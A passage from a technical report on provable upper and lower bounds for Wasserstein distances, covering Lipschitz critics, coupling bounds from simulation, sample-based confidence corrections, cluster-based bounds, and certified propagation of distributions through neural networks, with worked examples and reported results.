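The triangle inequality extends both bounds to further changes. If a compression step then moves each rounded input by at most 0.1, the total distance is at most 0.258 + 0.1 = 0.358 and at least 0.224 − 0.1 = 0.124, since the second step can undo at most 0.1 of the first. Each step widens the gap between the bounds, so a long series of loose bounds soon proves very little.

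### Critics with a proven slope

The diagonal was easy to guess because the effect of rounding was known. For photographs or embeddings, a tester would rather train a critic to find the test function. The critic's gap is a proven lower bound on W1 only if the critic can be proved 1-Lipschitz.

One way is to build the network from parts that can't stretch anything. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain, the Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts:

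$$\mathrm{Lip}(f_K\circ\cdots\circ f_1)\;\le\;\prod_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{Lip}(f_k).$$

The Lipschitz constant of a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix is the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Most activation functions have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. With such activations, keeping every matrix's spectral norm at or below 1 makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz throughout training. If a critic of this kind is badly trained, its lower bound may be loose, possibly zero, but it is still valid.

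Brau and colleagues point out that ordinary feed-forward networks built from standard layers, attention aside, all have some Lipschitz constant, but training leaves its value unknown. Dividing the gap by the product of the layers' constants gives a valid but usually very pessimistic bound. For example, if ten layers each have a spectral norm of 2, the product is 1,024, and a gap of 50 gives a proven bound of only about 0.05.

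A gradient penalty only discourages steep slopes, so it provides no Lipschitz constant to divide by. Spectral normalization can also leave a critic too steep, because it usually estimates the spectral norm by an iteration that approaches the true value from below. Dividing by an underestimate can leave a layer with a Lipschitz constant above 1. The Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of the squared weights) is a safe replacement because it is never below the spectral norm, but for a 512 × 512 matrix it can be up to 22.6 times too large, which would make the critic nearly flat.

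The proof also has to use the ground metric of the Wasserstein distance being bounded. A network that is 1-Lipschitz for Euclidean distance is also 1-Lipschitz for the sum of absolute coordinate differences, because that sum is never smaller than the Euclidean distance. If the ground metric is the largest absolute coordinate difference, the same network's Lipschitz constant can be as high as √d in d dimensions, and its gap has to be divided by that constant.

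### What means and covariances prove

For W2, Gelbrich's lower bound needs no critic, and it follows from a short calculation. Take any coupling of X and Y, with means m₁ and m₂ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂. Expanding the square gives

$$E\|X-Y\|^2=\|m_1-m_2\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_1+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_2-2\operatorname{tr}C,$$

where C holds the covariances between the coordinates of X and those of Y. Only C depends on the coupling, and it can't be arbitrarily large. On a line, a covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. In several dimensions, the corresponding limit is

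$$\operatorname{tr}C\;\le\;\operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}.$$

Substituting this limit into the first equation gives the Gaussian formula behind FID, so the expected squared distance under any coupling is at least the value of that formula. The bound is exact for two Gaussians because one of their couplings reaches the limit on C.

*Bounding Wasserstein distance with couplings* (Biswas and Mackey, 2021) uses two simpler lower bounds on W2: the distance between the means, and the gap between the root mean square lengths of X and Y. Gelbrich's bound is never weaker than either, because it is the W2 distance between two Gaussians with the same means and covariances as X and Y, and that distance satisfies the same two inequalities. It can be much stronger, for example when comparing a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions with another that has the same mean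 and variances but a correlation of 0.5 between neighboring coordinates, 0.25 between coordinates two apart, and so on. The means and the root mean square lengths match, so the simpler bounds are both zero, while Gelbrich's bound gives the true distance, about 3.7.

This bound is zero for a coin that pays 1 or −1 and a standard normal variable, because both have mean 0 and variance 1, but the W2 distance between them is 0.64. It also doesn't give a lower bound on W1, which can be much smaller than W2, as it is for the crashing robot. Since W1 never exceeds W2, a lower bound on W1 also holds for W2, and an upper bound on W2 also holds for W1.

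### Couplings from simulation

The rounding example already included a pairing. Biswas and Mackey show how to construct one when both distributions are the long-run output of a simulation. They study Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), in which a computer takes random steps through a space so that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its probability under a target distribution P. An exact step can require a pass through an entire dataset, so people use approximate steps that need less computation. The simulation then settles on some other distribution Q, and the question is how far Q is from P.

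Their answer is to run the two chains side by side on the same random numbers. At every moment the pair of positions is a draw from a coupling of the two chains' current distributions. If the targets are similar, the shared randomness pushes both chains in similar directions and they tend to stay close. With I independent pairs of chains of length T, of which the first S steps are discarded, the coupling upper bound is

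$$\mathrm{CUB}_p=\left(\frac{1}{I(T-S)}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{t=S+1}^{T}d\bigl(X_t^{(i)},Y_t^{(i)}\bigr)^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

They tested it on the two Gaussians in 100 dimensions, with five pairs of chains and 1,000 steps. The chains began at independent points, where the bound is √200 = 14.1, nearly four times the true distance of 3.7. As the chains ran, the bound fell well below 14.1 and below the plug-in estimate from 1,000 points on each side. It also stayed informative in higher dimensions, where the plug-in estimate did not.

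In a second test, they compared a sampler that accepts or rejects each proposed step with a version that accepts every step and takes less compute. The coupling bound on the resulting error was tighter than a theoretical bound derived specifically for that version in every dimension they tried. They then applied the method to Bayesian regressions with about 4,500 and 50,000 dimensions.

In this report's terms, though, CUB is an estimate of an upper bound. The theorem shows that the *expected value* of CUB to the power p is at least Wp to the power p if the chains start from their long-run distributions, so CUB from a finite run can be lower than Wp. Only the pairs of chains are independent of each other, and five pairs are too few for a useful high-confidence bound. If the chains start elsewhere, the bound also requires S to be large enough, which is often the hardest thing to prove about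 an MCMC run.

The coupling limits how tight the bound can get. More simulation makes the average more precise, but the average converges to the transport cost of this coupling, which may be far above the minimum. Papp and Sherlock (2022), in *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples*, found that even state-of-the-art couplings can give very loose bounds when used to measure how quickly a chain converges. A better coupling can tighten the bound. *Scalable couplings for the random walk Metropolis algorithm* (2022) used Biswas and Mackey's method to bound the error of a Laplace approximation, which replaces a complicated distribution with a Gaussian centered on its peak. The best of the couplings aligned the chains' random steps with the slopes of their two targets. Its upper bound on the squared W2 was close to a lower bound, so no other coupling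 could have improved it much.

### Upper and lower bounds from two samples

A tester usually has only n independent draws from P and n from Q, with no pairing or simulator. We assume all possible values lie in a set of diameter D, so no two are more than D apart.

Fix a 1-Lipschitz function f before looking at the samples. Its values can differ by at most D. Let Δ be the true gap between its averages under P and Q, and Δ̂ the gap between its averages on the two samples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of bounded independent quantities strays from its expected value, gives

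$$\Pr\bigl(\hat\Delta\ge\Delta+t\bigr)\le e^{-nt^2/D^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Pr\bigl(\hat\Delta\le\Delta-t\bigr)\le e^{-nt^2/D^2}.$$

The right-hand side equals δ when t = D√(ln(1/δ)/n).

The lower bound is now immediate. Δ can't exceed W1, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$W_1(P,Q)\;\ge\;\hat\Delta-D\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The upper bound applies the second inequality to a function that nobody has to find. Let f* be the best test function for P and Q, whose true gap is W1 itself. With probability at least 1 − δ, its gap on the samples is no lower than W1 − t. The plug-in estimate is the largest sample gap of *all* 1-Lipschitz functions, so it is at least as large as the gap of f*. Therefore

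$$W_1(P,Q)\;\le\;W_1(\hat P_n,\hat Q_n)+D\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The same argument shows that the plug-in value is biased upwards, because the expected sample gap of f* is W1 and the plug-in value is never below that gap. This bias is a drawback in an estimate, but it means that a valid upper bound needs only a small correction for samples that happen to give a low value.

For n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and D = 1, the correction is √(2.996/10,000) = 0.017. Both bounds hold at once with 95% confidence if each uses δ = 0.025, which raises the correction to 0.019.

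The function f in the lower bound must be chosen without using the samples that test it. For example, the distance to the nearest point of one sample from the cube separates that sample sharply from a second one, but the gap would nearly vanish on fresh samples. A tester should therefore train a critic on one part of the data and measure its gap on the rest. The tester can try several critics if the correction accounts for their number. With 100 critics, all fixed in advance, δ/100 replaces δ and the correction rises from 0.017 to 0.028.

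### What dimension does to the two bounds

The number of dimensions does not appear in either proof. It affects the bounds mostly through the plug-in value. It can also affect them through D, which is √20 = 4.47 for the 20-dimensional cube, so the correction for 10,000 points becomes 0.077.

In the rounding example, the true distance lies between 0.224 and 0.258. With 10,000 unpaired inputs in each format, the plug-in value would average at least 0.72, because the volume argument for the cube applies to any 10,000 points, rounded or not. The upper bound would therefore average at least 0.72 + 0.077 = 0.80, and even with a million inputs it would stay above 0.57. The bound is still valid, but the dimension makes it too loose to be of much use.

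The lower bound weakens only slightly. The diagonal function's gap on the samples would be close to 0.224, and subtracting 0.077 leaves a proven shift of about 0.147. The 0.077 correction is pessimistic because Hoeffding's inequality allows for values spread across the whole range of f, from 0 to 4.47, while the actual standard deviation is only 0.29. The empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the observed variance, would cut the correction to about 0.026. It is therefore much easier to prove that a 20-dimensional distribution has moved than to prove that it hasn't.

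A two-sided margin of error around the plug-in value is harder to get. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives one for W1. Besides corrections like the one above, it contains the terms λn^(−1/σ) and λ′m^(−1/σ′), one for each sample. Here σ and σ′ must exceed the Wasserstein dimensions of the two distributions. The constants λ and λ′ exist but have no stated values, so the margin cannot be computed. The upper bound above avoids these terms because it does not imply that the plug-in value is close to W1.

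A similar upper bound holds for other orders. Replacing one sampled point changes the p-th power of the plug-in value by at most D^p/n, which leads to

$$W_p(P,Q)^p\;\le\;W_p(\hat P_n,\hat Q_n)^p+D^p\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For W2, this gives a loose bound when the distance is small, because a sample can easily miss a little mass that lies far away. Even if the two samples were identical, with 10,000 points and D = 1 we could prove only that W2 is at most √0.017 = 0.13.

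### Why nobody can simply subtract the bias

If two samples from the same distribution are 0.72 apart, it is tempting to measure that gap and take it off. Papp and Sherlock worked out when this is legitimate. They draw two samples from P, called P̂ and P̂′, and one from Q, called Q̂, and consider

$$W_2^2(\hat Q,\hat P)-W_2^2(\hat P',\hat P).$$

When P and Q are equal, its expected value is correctly zero. They prove that the expected value is at least the squared W2 between P and Q if Q is more spread out than P, in the sense that the optimal transport map from Q to P never moves two points further apart. They call this a strong assumption and expect that people typically won't be able to verify it.

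Their counterexample shows what goes wrong without it. Let P be a standard Gaussian in the plane, and let Q have variances of 2 and 1/4, so it is wider than P in one direction and narrower in the other. The squared W2 between them is 0.42. With one point per sample, the expected squared distance is 4.25 between P and Q, 4 between two draws from P and 4.5 between two draws from Q. Subtracting the P baseline leaves 0.25, and subtracting the Q baseline leaves −0.25. Both are below 0.42, so neither estimate is an upper bound on average.

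The assumption does hold for MCMC chains that start more spread out than their target and stay that way. For these chains, Papp and Sherlock improved on coupling-based bounds on convergence time by up to a factor of ten.

Without the squares, the subtraction gives a *lower* bound that needs only independent samples:

$$E\left[W_2(\hat Q,\hat P)-W_2(\hat P',\hat P)\right]\;\le\;W_2(P,Q).$$

To see why, we can draw the points of Q̂ and P̂′ in pairs from an optimal coupling of Q and P. This doesn't change either term's expected value, because each term involves only one of these two samples, along with P̂. By the triangle inequality, the difference is at most the distance from Q̂ to P̂′, whose expected value is at most W2(P, Q). The same argument works for W1, where replacing a point of P̂ affects both terms. The correction for chance variation therefore grows by a factor of √3, to 0.030 for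 10,000 points per sample, δ = 0.05 and D = 1, but the tester gets a high-confidence lower bound without training a critic.

### Counting points in clusters

Useful upper bounds in high dimensions must use some property of the data. The tester who saw 100 clean robot trips did this by counting, and proved that W1 is at most 0.319. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to her plug-in value of zero would have given a weaker bound of 1.32 (with one distribution sampled, the correction is 10.8 × √(ln 20/200)).

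Figueiredo and colleagues turn this kind of counting into a general method that builds a short list of weighted points, P̂, from data and bounds its distance from the unknown distribution P.

It first sets aside some of the data (5,000 points in the experiments on real data) and runs k-means clustering on them to get M − 1 centers. Each center's region contains the points that are closer to it than to any other center and within a certain radius. The radius covers all the set-aside points in the cluster and is at least half the distance to a nearby center. The rest of the space is region M, whose center is the middle of the space. The proof holds for any regions that don't depend on the data used in the next step, so the quality of the clustering affects only how tight the result is.

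That step takes N fresh points and uses the share that falls in each region as the region's weight in P̂. For the true probability of each region, the method computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes from the exact binomial distribution and needs no large-sample approximation. The upper end is the largest probability at which a count this low or lower has at least a β/(2M) chance, and the lower end is the smallest probability at which a count this high or higher has at least that chance. Each of the 2M ends is wrong with probability at most β/(2M), so all the intervals are correct at once with probability at least 1 − β.

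What remains is to find the worst distribution that fits the intervals. Let ωᵢ be the unknown probability of region Cᵢ, πⱼ the weight of center cⱼ, and γᵢⱼ the mass that moves from the region to the center. The bound ε solves

$$\varepsilon^p=\max_{\omega,\gamma}\;\sum_{i,j}\Bigl(\max_{x\in C_i}\|x-c_j\|^p\Bigr)\gamma_{ij},$$

where the rows of γ add up to ω, the columns add up to π, every ωᵢ lies in its interval, and γᵢᵢ ≥ min(ωᵢ, πᵢ). The last condition keeps as much mass as possible in its own region. Without it, the maximization could choose absurdly wasteful plans. With it, every permitted plan is still a coupling, so even the most expensive one gives an upper bound on the distance. The price of each move is also a worst case, since it assumes that the mass sits at the far edge of its region.

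For example, suppose every possible value lies within 0.05 of one of two centers that are a distance 1 apart, and 6,000 of 10,000 fresh points fall near the first. For β = 0.05, the first region's probability is between about 58.9% and 61.1%. In the worst case, 1.1% of the mass has to move to the other center, over a distance of up to 1.05, and the other 98.9% moves at most 0.05. So W1 is at most 0.0116 + 0.0495 = 0.061, regardless of how many coordinates the points have.

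The minimum in the last condition makes this a mixed-integer linear program. For each region the solver must determine which of ωᵢ and πᵢ is smaller, and in principle the time can grow exponentially with M. Figueiredo and colleagues report that an ordinary machine generally needs a few seconds when M is below 200, but that larger problems often reached their ten-minute limit. They therefore use the triangle inequality to relax the problem, leaving a single integer decision. The relaxed version finished within minutes even for the largest cases.

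### From MiniBooNE to medical scans

Figueiredo and colleagues report W2 bounds with β = 10⁻⁶ for three real datasets: gas turbine emissions, particle physics measurements (MiniBooNE) and medical images (OCTMNIST). For each dataset, M = 100 and the space of possible values is a unit cube. They compare the results with a worst-case bound for the full sample, based on Fournier and Guillin's rates. The last column gives a baseline that needs no data. Every point of the cube is within √d/2 of its center, so a point mass at the center is at most √d/2 from P.

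| Dataset | Dimensions | Fresh points | Cluster bound | Relaxed version | Worst-case bound | No data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 11 | 31,733 | 0.76 | 1.03 | 2.96 | 1.66 |
| MiniBooNE | 50 | 125,064 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 11.77 | 3.54 |
| OCTMNIST | 784 | 92,477 | 6.92 | 8.66 | 58.87 | 14 |

On MiniBooNE, comparing with the worst-case bound makes the method look better than it is, because no two points in a 50-dimensional unit cube are more than 7.07 apart. The fair comparison is with half that distance, 3.54. The method's bound of 0.53 is less than a sixth of this and uses a list of only 100 points. For the medical images, the bound is half what it would be without data. According to the paper, the relaxed bounds are typically 10–30% higher, but on MiniBooNE the difference is 55%.

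In the synthetic tests, the method works better when the distribution is concentrated. For a uniform distribution in 100 dimensions, with a million fresh points, the W1 bound is 4.32. That is a quarter of the worst-case bound of 17.3, but only slightly better than the 5 guaranteed by a single point at the center, because a uniform distribution has no clusters to find. For a Gaussian in 100 dimensions, the W2 bound is 2.05, which is much better than 5. It improves further as the Gaussian gets narrower, while the worst-case bound stays the same. In two dimensions, with a million points from a uniform distribution, the older bound is slightly tighter, at 0.023 compared with 0.025.

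More clusters make the regions smaller but don't always help, because each region then has fewer points and a smaller share of β, so its interval is wide relative to its probability. In the synthetic tests, Figueiredo and colleagues chose the M from a grid that gave the lowest bound. Choosing M after seeing the results weakens the guarantee, but trying ten values raises the failure probability to at most 10⁻⁵.

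### Two unknown distributions

A drift monitor has two unknown distributions, last year's P and this year's Q. The triangle inequality joins them through their lists of points:

$$W_2(P,Q)\;\le\;\varepsilon_P+W_2(\hat P,\hat Q)+\varepsilon_Q.$$

The middle term is a linear program with 10,000 unknowns, which a computer solves easily. With errors like MiniBooNE's on both sides, the upper bound can't go below 1.06, even if the two lists are identical. The lower bound, W2(P̂, Q̂) − εP − εQ, proves a shift only if the lists are more than 1.06 apart. A critic can prove much smaller shifts, because with 125,064 fresh points from each year and the same δ of 10⁻⁶, the correction to a 1-Lipschitz critic's gap is only 7.07 × √(13.8/125,064) = 0.074. So a tester should use the clusters to limit the distance from above and a critic to prove that it isn't zero.

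### Support, independence and drift

All the high-confidence bounds above need a known, bounded set that contains every possible value. Scaling each feature by the largest and smallest values seen so far doesn't prove that the next value will stay in range. As with the robot's rewards, the limit has to come from outside the sample, for example from a sensor's physical range or from code that clips every value.

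The draws also have to be independent. Ten thousand frames from ten videos are closer to ten independent draws than to ten thousand. If the tester picks one frame from each video, n is 10 and the correction for D = 1 is 0.55 instead of 0.017. Steps within one agent episode and conversations with the same user raise the same problem.

Finally, the samples have to come from the distribution that the claim is about. A bound computed from March's data applies only to March's distribution. If the distribution has moved by at most r since then, by the triangle inequality the tester can add r to the upper bound, but she can't determine r from March's data.

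## Bounds on the outputs of a neural network

A bound computed from samples treats their source as a black box. If we have a network's weights, we can do better by working out how much the network amplifies a change in its inputs. We can then turn a bound on the inputs into a bound on the outputs. If we also know the input distribution, we can bound the output distribution without drawing any samples.

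### The global rule

Suppose a network f is L-Lipschitz. As with the image generator and its noise vector, f turns the cheapest coupling of two input distributions P and Q into a coupling of their outputs, and stretches each move by at most a factor of L. Writing f_#P for the pushforward of P under f,

$$W_p(f_\#P,f_\#Q)\;\le\;L\cdot W_p(P,Q).$$

The storage format that rounded 20 coordinates moved the inputs by at most 0.258 in W1. A network with Lipschitz constant L = 3 therefore moves the outputs by at most 0.774 in W1. There is no matching lower bound, because the outputs might not depend on whatever changed in the inputs.

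The hard part is finding a good L, since the product of the layers' constants is usually far too large. For example, suppose a network has two hidden neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and adds them. Its output is |x|, so the true L is 1. The hidden layer first maps x to the pair (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2, and adding two numbers can stretch them by √2 again. The product is 2 because it covers the case where both neurons are active at once, which never happens. Ten copies of this network in a row still compute |x|, but the product is 2^10 = 1,024.

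Even the true L can be pessimistic. It is the steepest slope anywhere, and the inputs may hardly ever go there.

### One point per cell

Quantization takes account of where the inputs are. We divide the input space into cells and move all the mass in each cell to one point. Running the network on these points takes one forward pass per point and adds no error beyond rounding. The outputs, each weighted by the mass of its cell, form a small discrete distribution that approximates the true output distribution.

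To bound the error, pair every input with the point of its own cell. Call the cells R_k, their points c_k, and the quantized distribution P̂. Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance*, prove that

$$W_p(f_\#P,f_\#\hat P)^p\;\le\;\sum_k\left(\alpha_k\int_{R_k}\|x-c_k\|^p\,dP(x)+\beta_k\,P(R_k)\right),$$

where the numbers α_k and β_k must satisfy

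$$\|f(x)-f(c_k)\|^p\le\alpha_k\|x-c_k\|^p+\beta_k\quad\text{for every }x\text{ in }R_k.$$

The simplest choice is to set β_k to 0 and α_k to the p-th power of the network's steepest slope inside cell k. Setting every α_k to L^p instead gives back the global rule.

For example, suppose the inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the network is a single neuron, f(x) = max(0, 4x − 3). Dividing [0, 1] into four equal cells gives the midpoints 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. An input is on average 0.0625 from the midpoint of its cell, so W1(P, P̂) = 0.0625. The steepest slope of f is 4, so the global rule gives a bound of 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25.

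But f is flat at zero up to x = 0.75, so three of the cells contribute nothing. The last cell holds a quarter of the mass and has a slope of 4, so the cell-by-cell bound is

$$\tfrac14\times4\times0.0625=0.0625.$$

This is the exact error. The true outputs have three quarters of their mass at 0 and the rest spread evenly from 0 to 1, while the list has three quarters at 0 and a quarter at f(0.875) = 0.5. The spread-out quarter has to move 0.25 on average, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625.

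The same lists can compare two networks. Let g(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) on the same inputs. The four points give outputs of 0, 0, 0 and 0.5 under f and 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.75 under g, and sorting shows that the lists are 0.125 apart. The error for g is also 0.0625, so by the triangle inequality the true distance is between 0 and 0.25, which doesn't even prove that the networks differ. With 40 cells both errors fall to 0.00625, and the distance is between 0.1125 and 0.1375. (It is 0.125.)

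### Slopes that hold everywhere in a cell

Nobody can read the slopes of a real network off a formula, so Figueiredo and colleagues use linear bound propagation, which works through the layers and bounds each output between two linear functions that are valid over a whole region. The steepness of those functions gives α_k. Alternatively, one can set α_k to zero and let β_k be the p-th power of the largest change in the output within the cell. This is useful for wide cells that hold little probability mass, as long as the output is bounded.

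The paper takes α_k from whichever of the two linear functions has the larger norm. When there is more than one output, the formula as printed can understate the slope by a factor of up to √2. For example, f(x) = (x, −x) for x between 0 and 1 has the valid lower limit (0, −x) and upper limit (x, 0). Both limits have norm 1, but the true slope is √2, because the first output equals its upper limit and the second equals its lower limit. Taking the limit with the larger norm separately for each output and then combining them fixes this.

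The theorem above assumes that P is known exactly. If the true input distribution is only known to lie within θ of P, the limits set by α_k and β_k have to hold for every possible input and not just inside the cell. The bound then becomes

$$\left(\alpha_{\max}\,(\theta+\theta_d)^p+\sum_k P(R_k)\,\beta_k\right)^{1/p},$$

where θ_d is the error from moving the inputs to the points and α_max is the largest α_k. Only the largest matters, because an adversary could use the whole allowance θ where the network is steepest. The paper's algorithm therefore starts with every β_k at zero, sorts the cells by α_k, and switches them one at a time to a fixed β_k, beginning with the steepest. It stops when the bound gets worse.

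In the example with θ = 0.1, and inputs that stay between 0 and 1, it goes like this:

| Cells switched | α_max | Sum of mass × β_k | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 0.650 |
| The last | 2.67 | 0.125 | 0.558 |
| The last two | 1.6 | 0.375 | 0.635 |

The algorithm returns 0.558. The triangle inequality gives a tighter bound of 0.4625, because drift of 0.1 in the inputs moves the outputs by at most 4 × 0.1 and the list is within 0.0625 of the outputs for P. As θ shrinks to zero, the algorithm's bound goes to 0.25, four times the 0.0625 that holds when P is known exactly. Figueiredo and colleagues point out this kind of jump. For large drift, the algorithm's bound is tighter. At θ = 0.2 it is 0.795, compared with 0.8625 from the triangle inequality. Both bounds are valid, so one can compute both and keep the smaller.

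### Cars, tanks and ten neurons

Systems that run in a loop, where each step's output is the next step's input, need the uncertain-input version. After one step the distribution is already an approximation, and its error carries into the next step. If each step is L-Lipschitz with L below 1 and each quantization adds an error of at most ε, the total error stays at or below Lε/(1 − L) however long the system runs. With L = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.4.

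Figueiredo and colleagues tested this on three simulated systems with random noise. The first is a layer of three sigmoid neurons, where a sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The second, Mountain Car, is a standard control problem about an underpowered car in a valley. The third, Quadruple-Tank, models four connected water tanks. The table gives W2 bounds on the distance between the true state and the list, next to Monte Carlo estimates of that distance computed from 500,000 samples.

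| System | Step | Estimate | Cell-based bound | Bound from the global L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three neurons | 1 | 0.012 | 0.121 | 0.202 |
| Three neurons | 50 | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.356 |
| Mountain Car | 1 | 0.026 | 0.055 | 0.063 |
| Mountain Car | 50 | 0.068 | 3.18 | 1.1 × 10^14 |
| Quadruple-Tank | 1 | 0.082 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| Quadruple-Tank | 50 | 0.077 | 0.479 | 0.479 |

The tanks follow a linear rule, which has the same steepest slope everywhere, so calculating the slope separately for each cell does not tighten the bound. For the three neurons, the bound after 50 steps is 16 times the estimate. This is loose but still informative, since two outputs of three sigmoids could be as much as 1.73 apart.

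The Mountain Car bound of 3.18 is far tighter than 10^14, but looser than a bound of about 2.6 that requires no quantization. The simulation clips both position and speed to between −0.5 and 1.2, so two states are at most about 2.4 apart before noise, and the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The cell-based bound exceeds this simpler bound from the seventh step on.

The paper's largest example is a 10-dimensional neural network with one layer of ten sigmoid neurons, each connected to a single input. The weights are 3, 0.03, 0.007, 0.005 and, for the other six, 0.001. The only neuron with a substantial weight receives an input whose standard deviation is 0.01. A sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so replacing the whole input distribution with a single point, its mean, already gives a W2 error of at most 0.012. The bounds for this network shrink as the list gets longer, but they are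 small to begin with. The example is a fair test of whether the code runs in ten dimensions, but it provides almost no evidence about ordinary networks of that width.

All the computations ran on one core of a laptop processor, and the paper gives no running times. The number of cells is a bigger concern. With L = 1 and inputs in a unit cube, the paper's theorem guarantees a W2 error of 0.1 with 400 equal cells in two dimensions, but the same guarantee requires about 3 × 10^16 cells in ten dimensions. Placing the points where the probability mass is concentrated works much better than using equal cells. In a four-dimensional test with 1,000 points, it cut the bound from 0.62 to 0.21. However, the number of cells needed still grows exponentially for inputs that actually vary in many directions.

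### Networks with random weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each, so even a fixed input produces a distribution of outputs. This output distribution shows how unsure the model is. *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2024) approximates it with a weighted mixture of Gaussians and bounds the W2 error.

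The method works through the network layer by layer, assuming that weights are jointly Gaussian within each layer and independent between layers. Multiplying a fixed input by Gaussian weights gives an exactly Gaussian result. The activation function would make this result non-Gaussian, so the method first quantizes the Gaussian to a list of points and passes them through the activation exactly. Multiplying each point by the next layer's random weights gives a Gaussian again, so 50 points become a mixture of 50 Gaussians. To stop the mixture growing, the method merges it into at most M components before moving to the next layer.

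Each of these steps has an error bound. The error from quantizing a Gaussian has a closed formula, because the mean and variance of a normal variable restricted to an interval are known exactly. Quantizing a standard normal variable to two points at ±0.80 gives a W2 error of 0.60, and using 16 well-placed points reduces the error to about 0.10. In several dimensions, the points form a grid along the main axes of the covariance, and the total squared error is the sum of the one-dimensional squared errors, each multiplied by the variance along its axis.

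Whether this is practical depends on how many axes have large variance. With ten axes of variance 1, a grid with two points on each axis has 1,024 points and leaves an error of 1.9, compared with 3.2 for a single point. If nine of the ten variances are instead 0.0001, 16 points along the remaining axis reduce the error to about 0.10.

The merging step requires the Wasserstein distance between two Gaussian mixtures, which has no closed form. The method therefore considers only couplings that match whole Gaussians with whole Gaussians, and computes the distance between each pair with the closed form behind FID. A small linear program then finds the best of these couplings. Any coupling gives an upper bound on the true distance, so the result can be used in a certified bound.

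Adams and colleagues prove that the total error can be made as small as you like by using more points and components. Their experiments include fully connected and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. One illustration uses a network with a single hidden layer of 64 neurons and a mixture of ten Gaussians. They find empirically that small mixtures are generally accurate, though a measured error isn't a certified bound. They also report that achieving a small error takes more computation as networks get deeper.

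Error grows with depth because each layer amplifies the error from the previous layer and then adds its own. If every layer doubles the error and adds 0.01, the error after ten layers is 0.01 × (2^10 − 1), or about 10. To keep the total to 0.1, each layer would have to add no more than 0.0001, which requires far more points. The guarantee also covers only a finite list of inputs chosen in advance, not the inputs between them.

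### Guaranteed distribution functions

When the output is a single number, W1 is the area between two cumulative distribution functions, so bounds on those functions are enough to bound W1. For a network with fixed weights and random inputs, Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025) compute provable lower and upper bounds on the output's cumulative distribution function in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*.

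They use the fact that a network with ReLU activations, max(0, x), divides the input space into polytopes (regions with straight edges) and is linear on each. The neuron in the example above has two such regions, [0, 0.75] and [0.75, 1]. To find the probability that the output is at most y, they take the part of each region where the output is at most y, cut it into triangles (or their higher-dimensional equivalents), and integrate the input density over them. The integrals are exact if the density is a polynomial on each piece. In the example, F(y) = (3 + y)/4 for y between 0 and 1.

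Other activations are curved, so the method encloses each one between straight segments. Where the curve is convex, chords lie above it and tangents lie below. Together, the segments form two ReLU networks, one never below the original network and one never above it. Where a later layer has a negative weight, the upper and lower bounds swap places. The method also bounds a complicated input density above and below by constants on small pieces. Using more and smaller segments brings the upper and lower bounds arbitrarily close together. The method works for a wide class of activations, including tanh and softmax, and for convolutional networks.

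Suppose we have such envelopes for two output distributions, with F between F⁻ and F⁺, and G between G⁻ and G⁺. At each y the gap |F − G| is largest when the curves sit at opposite edges of their envelopes, and smallest when they are as close as the envelopes allow. Therefore

$$\int\max\bigl(0,\;F^--G^+,\;G^--F^+\bigr)dy\;\le\;W_1\;\le\;\int\max\bigl(F^+-G^-,\;G^+-F^-\bigr)dy.$$

If the outputs range over an interval of length 1, the middles of the envelopes are 0.1 apart throughout, and each envelope is 0.02 wide, then W1 is between 0.08 and 0.12. In general, the upper and lower bounds on W1 differ by at most the total area of the two envelopes.

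The largest network whose size Kofnov and colleagues state has three layers of 32, 16 and 8 ReLU neurons, and predicts diabetes progression from a patient's measurements. When they added noise to one measurement per patient, the curves were 0.013 apart on average. On two other small datasets, with one to three random inputs, the average gap was between 0.00008 and 0.076. If both distributions had an average gap of 0.013, the bracket on W1 would be about 2.7% of the output range wide. However, they evaluated the diabetes network's curves at only 20 values of y. The curves could rise anywhere between those values, which can add about another 5% of the range for each distribution. Evaluating the curves at more values would fix this. The paper gives no running times.

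They also report that Monte Carlo curves from 100 million samples fall outside the guaranteed curves at many points, 7 out of 20 on average for the diabetes network. Sampling is still accurate here. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far a sample's distribution function can be from the true one. With that many samples, it gives a band about 0.0005 wide that fails to contain the true curve with a probability of at most one in a million. This band is 25 times narrower than the average gap of 0.013 between the guaranteed curves. The sampled curve falls outside mainly where the true curve is nearly flat and the guaranteed curves almost touch.

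The method is most useful on those flat stretches, which are often the tails. A sample of 100 million is too small to show that a dangerous output has a probability below one in a billion. For the bulk of a single output's distribution, sampling is simpler and gives tighter bounds.

### The problem of size

The diabetes network has about a thousand weights. Large language models have billions, and none of these three papers attempts a network of that size. A faster computer would not be enough, because the number of linear regions in a ReLU network can grow like its width to the power of the number of inputs times the number of layers. For three layers of width 32, that is about 33,000 regions with one random input and 10^45 with ten. Kofnov and colleagues leave larger networks to future work.

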